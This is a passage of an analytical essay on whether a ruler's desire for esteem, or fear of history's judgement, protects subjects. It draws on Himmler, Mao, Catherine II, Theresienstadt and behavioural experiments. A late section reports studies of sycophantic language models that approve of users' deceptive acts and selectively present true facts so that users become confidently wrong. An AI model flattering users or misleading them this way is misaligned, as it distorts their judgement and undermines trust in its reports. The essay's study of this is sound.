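A ruler who fears posterity's judgement can also try to keep posterity from finding out. On 4 October 1943 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, spoke to its senior officers in Posen, now Poznań in Poland. He talked openly about exterminating the Jews and called it "an unwritten and never-to-be-written page of glory in our history", as translated in the Jewish Virtual Library's *The “Final Solution”*. According to *Himmler's Posen speech*, he told the officers that they could discuss it among themselves but would never speak of it in public.

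Himmler evidently believed that the killing made him praiseworthy, in Smith's sense of deserving praise, but did not expect most people to praise it and was prepared to do without. In 1943 he had to worry about the Allies and the German public as well as posterity. Many historians think he also wanted to bind his listeners to the regime by making sure that none of them could later claim ignorance.

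The wish to escape condemnation led the SS to kill more people. From 1942 an officer named Paul Blobel directed an SS operation to destroy evidence of its mass murders by digging up graves and burning the bodies. Prisoners did the work, and the SS murdered most of them afterwards because they were witnesses. At Treblinka the SS demolished the camp, ploughed the ground and built a farmhouse there.

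The attempt failed. Some of the prisoners escaped and described what they had done. The historian Emanuel Ringelblum and his colleagues buried thousands of documents in metal boxes and milk cans in the Warsaw ghetto, and searchers found two of the three caches after the war. Himmler had kept a typescript and a recording of his speech, and prosecutors used the typescript at Nuremberg. But investigators could look for this evidence only because Germany had lost.

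Before Belgium took over the Congo from Leopold II in 1908, his staff spent eight days burning the colony's records in Brussels. According to Adam Hochschild, Leopold told an aide that the Belgians could have his Congo but had no right to know what he had done there.

### When the regime writes its own history

Posterity can judge a ruler independently only if it can learn what he did and is free to condemn it. Chinese emperors could expect some independence from later historians because dynasties fell. Chaussende explains that each new dynasty took on writing the history of the one before. Taizong commissioned five such histories in 629, and the first official history of his own dynasty appeared in 945, after its fall. The new rulers did not depend on the old dynasty's good name, though they were not neutral, since they usually had to explain why it deserved to lose power.

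A regime that never ended would have no successor to write about it. It would keep the archives, employ the historians and decide what children learned about its founder. At least one perpetrator seems to have counted on this. Kurt Gerstein, an SS officer who tried to alert foreign diplomats to the gassings, reported that an official had suggested burning the bodies in case a later generation did not understand. Odilo Globocnik, who ran several of the death camps, supposedly replied that if such a weak generation ever came, Nazism would have been for nothing. He wanted to bury bronze plaques with the bodies to record who had had the courage to do it. Gerstein got some details of the conversation wrong, so the words are uncertain, but the reasoning is clear enough that the killers would have had much less to hide if Nazis had raised every later generation.

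A change of ruler can sometimes be enough to expose a former ruler to judgement, even if the regime survives. Hamilton remarked that new officeholders often try to prove their ability by undoing what their predecessors did. In 1956, three years after Stalin's death, Nikita Khrushchev denounced some of Stalin's crimes to a closed session of the Communist Party. The party still ruled, but Khrushchev had something to gain by condemning Stalin. The Soviet authorities did not publish the speech until 1989, however.

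Mao Zedong feared being denounced after his death, as Khrushchev had denounced Stalin. By 1962, a famine caused largely by Mao's policies had killed tens of millions of people in China. According to the family of Liu Shaoqi, the country's president, Liu told Mao that history would hold the two of them responsible, and that the books would record that people had eaten one another. Mao asked what would happen after he died. Four years later he launched the Cultural Revolution, in which his supporters attacked Liu as "China's Khrushchev", and Liu died in custody in 1969. Many historians think Mao was partly trying to get rid of anyone who might denounce him after his death. If they are right, fear of posterity's judgement made him more dangerous.

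The party dropped many of Mao's policies after he died, but it still needed him as its founder. In 1981 it declared that his achievements came first and his mistakes second. The journalist Yang Jisheng later spent years gathering evidence of the famine from provincial archives. He published the result, *Tombstone*, in Hong Kong in 2008, and the mainland authorities banned it.

Mao had to die and leave power to someone else. A ruler with very advanced machines might use them to live far longer, or to hold his successors to his instructions, and then nobody could gain by telling the truth about him. Machines might also help him control what people know. Ringelblum's papers survived because the SS did not find them, and a state that could search every building and read every message would miss less. Alexander's colony ships would help if they carried full archives beyond the ruler's reach, since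 he could not alter every copy, but he might choose what went on board and who travelled with it.

### Fear of overthrow or exposure

Few rulers can be certain that their regime will last, and even a secure one may worry that somebody has buried a record of its crimes. Small risks also add up over time, so a regime with a one in a thousand chance of falling each year has about a 63% chance of falling within a thousand years. A ruler who cared about his reputation for all time would have to expect that historians would eventually be free to write about him, and he might decide that it was safest to do nothing he would need to hide.

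This gives a dependent population some hope while the ruler's hold on power is still uncertain. The hope shrinks as his machines become more reliable, because the yearly risk may fall low enough for him to ignore. He can also reduce the risk by watching people more closely or by killing those who might accuse him. Two days after the first Posen speech, Himmler told a meeting of party leaders why the SS was killing Jewish children. *Himmler Speech* quotes him as saying he had no right to let them grow up and take revenge on "our sons and grandsons".

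Fear of exposure probably restrains a ruler most before he has done anything terrible. Afterwards, treating people well cannot undo the crime, and survivors can testify to it. Some people still try to make amends late in life, as Washington did in his will.

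## How cheaply a wish for esteem can be satisfied by appearances

A ruler who wants people to think he is kind can look after his subjects or pretend to. Pretending gives him cosmetic satisfaction, meaning he gains esteem for treating people well without doing so. His choice depends mainly on how much he would have to give up to really look after them and how likely people are to notice he is pretending.

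### When real care is worth more than a show

A simple model makes the choice easier to follow. Its numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration.

Suppose a ruler gains esteem worth *E* to him by seeming kind. If he really is kind, he keeps it. If the kindness is false, there is a probability *q* that people find out and he loses it. Real care costs him *c* more than the show does. Finally, *D* is whatever he gains by leaving people unprotected, such as the pleasure of dominating them or the freedom to get rid of anyone who annoys him. Leaving out the cost of the show itself, which he pays either way:

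- Real care is worth *E* − *c*.
- A show is worth (1 − *q*)*E* + *D*.

So real care wins when *qE* is greater than *c* + *D*. With *E* = 100, four cases look like this:

| Chance of exposure (*q*) | Extra cost of real care (*c*) | Value of leaving people unprotected (*D*) | *qE* | *c* + *D* | Better choice for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 20 | real care |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 20 | show |
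| 0.1 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 | real care |
| 0.1 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 13 | show |

The third case is Scott Alexander's hope that care will become very cheap, and the fourth is the reply on LessWrong that a ruler may also enjoy having people at his mercy. Economic growth can reduce *c* almost to zero, but it does not reduce *D*.

A ruler can also reduce *q*, as the Nazi regime did after August 1941, when its doctors moved the killing of patients into scattered hospital wards. If he reduces *q* to zero, his desire for esteem protects nobody, however strong it is.

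The model would be more realistic if it allowed for contempt, since people who discover a fraud may despise the ruler more than if he had never pretended. If their contempt means he loses a further 50, he stands to lose 150 in the fourth case. A one-in-ten chance of losing 150 is an expected loss of 15, which is more than 13, so real care is again the better choice for him.

The other change, which works against the population, is that people may refuse to believe in real kindness. If they do so with probability *r*, the ruler's reason to be kind shrinks to (*q* − *r*)*E*. In the first case, an *r* of 0.15 cuts it from 30 to 15, and the ruler does better by faking kindness. So suspicion helps only if people can tell real care from false, because if they believe nothing, the ruler has as little reason to be kind as if they believed everything.

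Audiences may also be rather easy to fool. *Corporations in the Economy of Esteem* describes a well-known bias towards explaining others' behaviour by their character even when the situation explains it just as well. People who watch a ruler comfort a sick child are therefore inclined to think him kind, even if they know that he arranged for it to be filmed.

### Experiments on people who want to seem fair

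*Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) combined the results of 117 papers and found that people act more generously when someone is watching, but only slightly. The correlation between being observed and acting generously was 0.14, so observation accounted for about 2% of the variation in generosity. The effect was stronger when people expected others to respond to what they did, and weaker outside the laboratory. Both findings are discouraging for a dependent population, which has almost no way to respond to what its rulers do.

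An audience seems to have some effect on how people behave even when it can do nothing to them. Manna and Stringhi (2025), in *Purely hedonic image concerns and audience size*, gave 236 students in Milan a choice between splitting €10 equally with a charity and keeping €9. Without an audience, the students shared equally 42% of the time. In other sessions, a few observers in the room saw each choice beside a code number and did not know who had made it. They could not communicate and earned the same whatever happened. In these sessions, the students shared equally 52% of the time. The increase was 13 percentage points with seven observers and only six with two, and the smaller increase could easily be chance.

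The observers were about as powerless as a dependent population would be, and they still made a difference, though a fairly small one. The combined result for both audiences only just reached statistical significance. The students also had no reason to doubt the observers' sincerity, whereas a ruler would know that his subjects feared him.

Other experiments suggest that many people care more about looking fair than about being fair. These experiments use the dictator game, in which one person divides money and the other has to accept the result. In *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm* (Andreoni and Bernheim, 2009), one student in each pair was assigned to divide $20. At the end, everyone in the room learned who had been given this role and how much each partner got. But sometimes chance determined the split instead of the student, and the audience could not tell when it had.

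In one version, chance would give one of the two partners $1 and the other $19. When chance could not have decided the split, 69% of the students divided the money equally and only 3% gave their partner $1. When there was a 75% probability that chance had decided, only 34% divided it equally and 48% gave $1, the only mean gift that people might blame on bad luck. In another version, chance would give one partner nothing, and no student gave $1. Some gave nothing instead, and more did so as it became more likely that chance had decided.

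Only 29 students divided the money in the $1 version, so the percentages are imprecise. But Kim and Kim (2019), in *Social image or social Norm?*, repeated the experiment and again found that students chose the division that chance would have produced. They added a version in which the partner always learned whether chance or the student had decided. Many students still gave less as chance became more likely to intervene, apparently because a selfish division now seemed more acceptable. But the students' behaviour differed between the two versions, so being able to hide who had decided also mattered.

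Rulers have similar excuses. Bad weather or bad government can cause a famine, and people far away may not know which did. For years the Chinese authorities called the famine under Mao the "three years of natural disasters". In the model, a good excuse reduces *q*, because people can see the hunger but can't blame the ruler for it.

People also make excuses to themselves. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), participants chose between two options: $6 for themselves and $1 for someone else, or $5 each. When they could see both people's payments, 74% chose the equal split. In another version, they could see only their own. The other person's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, so that taking $6 would give the other person $5. Participants could find out which by clicking a button, free of charge. Many didn't click, and when the payments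 were the same as before, only 37% chose the equal split.

One possible explanation was that clicking took effort or that participants wanted to impress the experimenters. Larson and Capra (2009) tried to rule this out in a comment on the experiment. Participants had to open one of two folders, whether or not they wanted to know the other person's payments, and took their money from envelopes so that the researchers could not learn who had chosen what. The share choosing equal payments fell from 78% to 22%. Everyone who had declined the information took the $6. Only 27 people made these choices, so the result mainly adds support to the original finding.

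Much larger reviews support it. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people and found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid this information than when they were given it. But in the 14 studies covered by *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025), the share who avoided it ranged from 16% to 73%, and the paper also reports some experiments, in Norway and with charitable donations, that did not find the usual pattern.

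People avoid such information only partly to protect their self-image. In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2021) repeated the experiment with 4,626 people and added a version in which the decision-maker's payment went to a third person. Participants in that version could not be selfish, so they needed no excuse for selfishness, yet many still avoided the information. From the difference between the versions, they concluded that concern for one's image explained at most 19% to 34% of the avoidance in the original design. The rest might come from laziness, inattention, confusion or a dislike of choosing between people.

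It matters little to the people affected whether someone who could have helped them was protecting his self-image or not paying attention, but the cause does affect what might help. Grossman and Hua describe an experiment in which far fewer people stayed ignorant when they were shown the information unless they refused it. A ruler who received the death rates every morning would probably act on them more often than one who had to ask for them, and his staff would usually decide whether he had to ask.

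All these experiments used small sums, and many used students, so they cannot show what a ruler would do with millions of lives at stake. But they do show that people can prefer a convenient excuse without being especially wicked.

### Catherine II and the philosophes

Catherine II of Russia, who took the throne from her husband in 1762, wanted the admiration of the French writers known as the philosophes, and she won it with fairly little effort. She exchanged letters with Voltaire for about 15 years. When Denis Diderot needed money in 1765, she bought his library, let him keep the books and paid him a salary to look after them. In 1767 she published an *Instruction* for a commission that was to write a new code of laws. She had copied much of it from the French philosopher Montesquieu and the Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria, and the French authorities banned it as too radical.

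Roughly half of Catherine's Russian subjects were serfs, legally bound to a landlord. In 1765 she let landlords send serfs to hard labour in Siberia. In August 1767, while the commission was meeting, her government threatened serfs with flogging and hard labour for life if they petitioned her against their masters. In 1783 she tied peasants in much of Ukraine to the land. She also gave hundreds of thousands of peasants to her favourites and officials, although the historian Isabel de Madariaga has argued that most of these peasants were already serfs on estates taken from Poland.

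In 1769 Catherine the Great wrote to Voltaire that every peasant in Russia could eat chicken when he liked, and that in some provinces they had come to prefer turkey. Voltaire, who never went to Russia, continued to praise her.

Diderot did go to Russia. He spent several months in St Petersburg in 1773 and 1774, talked with Catherine regularly and sent her questions about the relations between masters and serfs. Afterwards he wrote a commentary on her *Instruction* that called her a despot and urged her to give up that kind of power. The philosopher who had a closer look at Russia thought less of her government, but most of Europe did not hear his criticism, because he was polite and she was paying him, and he did not publish it. Catherine read the commentary only after his death, when his library and papers reached her, and she was furious.

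Catherine seems to have been at least partly sincere. Before she took power, she wrote in her private notes that making slaves of people born free was contrary to Christianity and justice. Early drafts of the *Instruction* opposed serfdom more strongly, but her advisers persuaded her to cut those passages. The nobles who owned the serfs also served as officers in her army and had helped put her on the throne, so she might have lost the crown if she had freed the serfs.

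If Catherine the Great had had loyal machines, she would not have needed the nobles, and she would have given up much less by really helping the serfs. She might then have freed them to please Voltaire and herself, or she might have left them as they were because Voltaire was already pleased with her.

Historians think that when Catherine the Great travelled to the Crimea with foreign ambassadors in 1787, her minister Grigory Potemkin decorated real towns to impress the visitors, as many governments do before an important visit. The more famous story, that he lined the route with painted villages where nobody lived, is mostly a legend.

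### The Red Cross at Theresienstadt

The SS ran Theresienstadt, in what is now the Czech Republic, as a ghetto and transit camp for Jews. About 140,000 people passed through it. Roughly 33,000 died there, mostly of hunger and disease, and the SS sent nearly 90,000 others on to killing centres, ghettos and camps further east, where almost all of them died.

In the autumn of 1943 the Germans deported about 470 Jews from Denmark to Theresienstadt. Danish officials kept asking about them and wanted to visit, and the Germans eventually agreed. The SS spent months preparing, and had prisoners paint houses, plant gardens and build a playground. In May 1944 the SS sent about 7,500 people to Auschwitz, partly to make Theresienstadt look less crowded.

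The visit took place on 23 June 1944. Two Danish officials and Maurice Rossel, a young Swiss delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross, followed a planned route with SS officers beside them. They saw a football match and part of a children's opera. Paul Eppstein, whom the SS had made head of the Jewish council and would shoot three months later, described life in the town as the SS had instructed.

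Rossel wrote a favourable report that described an almost normal provincial town. He called it a final camp, meaning that the Germans did not normally send people on from there. The visitors had not insisted on talking to prisoners in private, and they did not have a list of everyone who had arrived, which would have let them ask where the others were. When the film-maker Claude Lanzmann interviewed him in 1979, Rossel said that he would still sign the report.

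The SS had also kept several thousand people from Theresienstadt together as families in a separate part of Auschwitz. Many historians think the SS wanted them available in case the Red Cross asked to see where the deportees had gone. After the June visit, this precaution was less necessary. In July the SS murdered between 6,000 and 7,000 of the prisoners. If the historians are right, the threat of inspection had kept these people alive for a while, and the success of the staged visit helped end their protection.

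The SS then forced prisoners to make a propaganda film about the town. That autumn it deported about 18,000 more people to Auschwitz, including the film's director, Kurt Gerron, and many of its performers.

The Danish Jews in Theresienstadt did much better. The Germans kept a promise to Denmark not to deport them any further. About 50 died in the camp, and nearly all the others reached Sweden in April 1945. Danish officials had kept asking about particular people by name. The Germans could satisfy a general question about conditions by painting a street, but that did not help them answer whether a certain man was still alive.

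Denmark also had some leverage, because its farms supplied Germany with a good deal of food.

### A prize and a signature

A ruler can appear to care about humanity for much less than a model town costs. In 2008 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, accepted $3 million from President Obiang of Equatorial Guinea for a life sciences prize to be named after him. That was a few dollars for each person he ruled. The people most likely to admire him for it were foreign scientists and diplomats, who would never have to rely on his country's hospitals.

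Human rights groups, scientists and writers protested, and UNESCO suspended the prize in 2010. African governments continued to support it. In March 2012 UNESCO's board voted by 33 to 18 to go ahead but named the prize after the country instead of the president, and UNESCO first awarded it that July. So Obiang lost part of what he had paid for, and the quarrel drew attention to the poverty he presumably wanted people to forget. This fits Brennan and Pettit's claim that nobody can buy esteem. But there is no sign that the embarrassment led him to spend more on his people. The model depends on the assumption that a ruler who expects exposure will turn to real care, but some rulers may just look for a more convincing way to appear caring.

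A government can also sign a treaty against torture for show, without changing what happens in its prisons. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, compared governments' repression between 1976 and 1999 with the human rights treaties they had ratified. Ratification did not lead to better treatment, and sometimes treatment got worse afterwards. They suggest that governments signed for appearances and that signing could even shield them from further pressure. But countries whose citizens belonged to more international organisations treated people better, so the ideals behind the treaties may have helped where people could press for them.

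The political scientist Beth Simmons was more hopeful in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She found that treaties improved practice in many countries, mainly those that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships. In such countries a treaty gives people something to cite in court, puts new laws on the agenda and helps campaigners to organise. People in stable democracies have less need to use treaties in these ways, and in stable dictatorships doing so is too dangerous. Dependent populations would be in the position of people in the most secure dictatorships, without usable courts or any safe way to organise, so Simmons's result is not good news for them.

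Part of the disagreement may come from the data. The political scientist Christopher Fariss has argued that human rights monitors look harder and apply stricter standards than they did in the 1970s, so countries can improve without their scores improving. When he corrected for this, governments that had ratified more treaties treated people better. That makes the most pessimistic reading of the 2005 study less likely, but it does not show that ratification caused the better treatment, since governments that already intend to behave well may be the ones that ratify.

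### Autocrats who rule by image

Many modern dictators depend on a good image at home. The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman call them "spin dictators" in their 2022 book of that name. Such a ruler holds elections, allows a few critical newspapers and persuades most people that he is competent. He avoids mass killing because people would notice and think worse of him. By Guriev and Treisman's count, the share of dictators taking power who fitted this description rose from about one in eight in the 1970s to just over half in the 2000s, while the share who ruled mainly by open fear fell from about 60% to less than 10%.

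This is some of the better evidence that a wish to look good can save lives. A dictator who jails an opponent on a false tax fraud charge does a serious wrong, but less harm than one who shoots a thousand people in a stadium.

Keeping up an image can also be expensive. In Peru under Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s, the intelligence chief Vladimiro Montesinos bribed judges, politicians and the owners of television stations, and kept receipts. The economists John McMillan and Pablo Zoido studied these records in *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004) and found that a typical bribe to a television owner was about a hundred times as large as one to a politician. Montesinos evidently thought that television was the greatest danger to him. He had not bribed the owners of Canal N, a small cable channel. In September 2000 it broadcast a video of him paying a congressman, and two months later the government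 had fallen.

Fujimori's image mattered so much because Peruvians could turn against him. Guriev and Treisman think violence has become less attractive to dictators mainly because modern economies need educated workers, who are hard to govern by terror, and because other countries watch more closely. If machines did the work, the first reason would disappear. Spin dictators also return to fear when spin stops working. Vladimir Putin relied largely on his image in his early years in power, but his government now jails ordinary people for criticising the war in Ukraine.

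### What AI changes

AI could make false kindness much harder to detect. The SS needed months of work and thousands of prisoners to deceive three visitors for a day. A ruler with today's tools could produce videos of well-fed villagers for almost nothing, and software could answer foreigners' letters in the villagers' names. If he also controlled every phone and network, no real villager could contradict the videos or letters. All of this would reduce *q*.

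Fabricated evidence can also weaken belief in genuine evidence. *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), by the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, reports survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. When a politician falsely dismissed a true report of a scandal as misinformation, he won back some support if the report was written, but generally not if there was a video. Video may lose this advantage as people see more convincing fakes. People might then also dismiss genuine film of hospitals built by a kind ruler, and he would have less reason to build them.

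Machines can also change what the ruler sees. In *Artificial Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions by altering the appearance of interaction partners* (2023), participants gave a partner slightly less money when a filter blurred the partner's picture. Blurring did not affect how much they gave to charity. A ruler who saw his subjects only on a screen might also find them easier to neglect, though the effect was small and came from a laboratory game.

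Independent checking is becoming easier too. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), by the economist Luis Martínez, compares official growth figures with satellite pictures of lights at night. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported considerably more growth than democracies, and Martínez estimated that they exaggerate yearly growth by about 35%. In 2020 BuzzFeed News journalists noticed blank patches in the satellite images on a Chinese mapping service. They looked up the same places elsewhere and identified more than 260 buildings in Xinjiang that appeared to be fortified detention compounds. By then the Chinese government had taken foreign diplomats and reporters on tours of what it called vocational training centres.

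That search took people months, and AI could now do much of the sorting. It could also compare thousands of official statements and detect when names stop appearing, the check nobody made at Theresienstadt. But satellite images don't show what guards do under a roof, and someone has to be free to launch the satellite and publish the images. Competing governments can inspect one another, but a sole ruler would own the satellites and could decide who looked at the images. Easier checking would then help his subjects only if he had allowed it before he had anything to hide.

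### Flattery by machines

Courtiers have long flattered rulers, but a courtier may be caught lying, get tired or want a favour, whereas a language model can agree with its user all day. Researchers call models' tendency to agree with users sycophancy. It seems to arise partly because developers train models on people's ratings, and people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after users complained that it praised almost anything they said.

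Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) and found that the models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers more highly and trusted it more. Such a model would be a bad adviser for a ruler, because it would make him less likely to put things right and more likely to consult it again.

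People do not always recognise such flattery. Steve Rathje and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025) that participants saw a chatbot that agreed with them as unbiased and one that disagreed as biased.

A ruler who knows that his adviser flatters him may still be misled. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Kartik Chandra and colleagues, 2026) mathematically models a perfectly rational user who talks to a chatbot that tends to confirm his opinions. The user could still become confident of something false, even if he knew that the chatbot might be flattering him and even if it told him only true things, because it could select which ones. An adviser could similarly mention every new clinic and leave out every closed one. This is a theoretical result about an imaginary user, but real rulers are unlikely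 to reason better.

### Whether false praise is enough

The model can include Adam Smith's point that false praise does not satisfy a ruler who wants to deserve esteem. Suppose that believing he deserves praise is worth *S* to him, and that he loses this belief if he only makes a show of care, unless he deceives himself. If *s* is the chance that he fails to deceive himself, real care is better for him than a show when *qE* + *sS* is greater than *c* + *D*.

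In the fourth case, where *qE* was 10 and the right side was 13, let *S* be 10. A ruler who is completely honest with himself has an *s* of 1, so the left side is 20 and he chooses real care. If he deceives himself four times out of five, the left side is only 12 and he chooses the show. Even a modest wish to deserve esteem can therefore lead a ruler to choose real care, but self-deception can cancel its effect.

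The experiments give some reason to think that the wish is real. Most of Larson and Capra's participants gave up a dollar to help a stranger when they knew what their choice would do, even though nobody could ever find out what they had chosen. *Corporations in the Economy of Esteem* cites another experiment in which more than half of the people who found a wallet on a New York street posted it back with the money inside. But many people who will not knowingly be unfair still seem willing to avoid learning what their choice would do.

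A ruler's staff may stage a show of success for him without his knowledge. Li Zhisui, Mao's doctor, recalled in *The Private Life of Chairman Mao* (1994) a train journey in 1958 through fields that seemed to promise an enormous harvest. He later heard that officials in Hubei had ordered peasants to dig up rice plants from distant fields and replant them along Mao's route. Scholars have questioned parts of the memoir, but there is plenty of other evidence that officials exaggerated harvests to please Mao, and that the state took grain from starving villages based on those figures. Mao did not have to deceive himself at first, because people who feared him hid the truth. When the defence minister Peng Dehuai criticised the Great Leap Forward in 1959, Mao dismissed him, and others learned not to bring bad news.

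A ruler can also know exactly what he is doing and change his mind about what deserves praise, as Himmler did, so accurate information about his actions would not trouble him.

More hopefully, a pretence of kindness could become sincere. *Corporations in the Economy of Esteem* draws on Aristotle for the idea that people who act virtuously to win esteem may get used to it and eventually do it even without that reward. This seems plausible for a ruler who funds real hospitals to win applause, because he is getting used to helping people. But a ruler who stages visits to a fake hospital is not helping anyone, so habit is unlikely to make him kind.

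AI could also make self-deception harder. An AI adviser need not fear for its life or hope for promotion, so it could tell a ruler the kinds of things Mao's officials were afraid to tell him. A ruler who sincerely wanted to deserve praise could have it report every morning how many of his subjects had died of hunger. But he would have to set this up himself, and he could turn it off if the numbers upset him.
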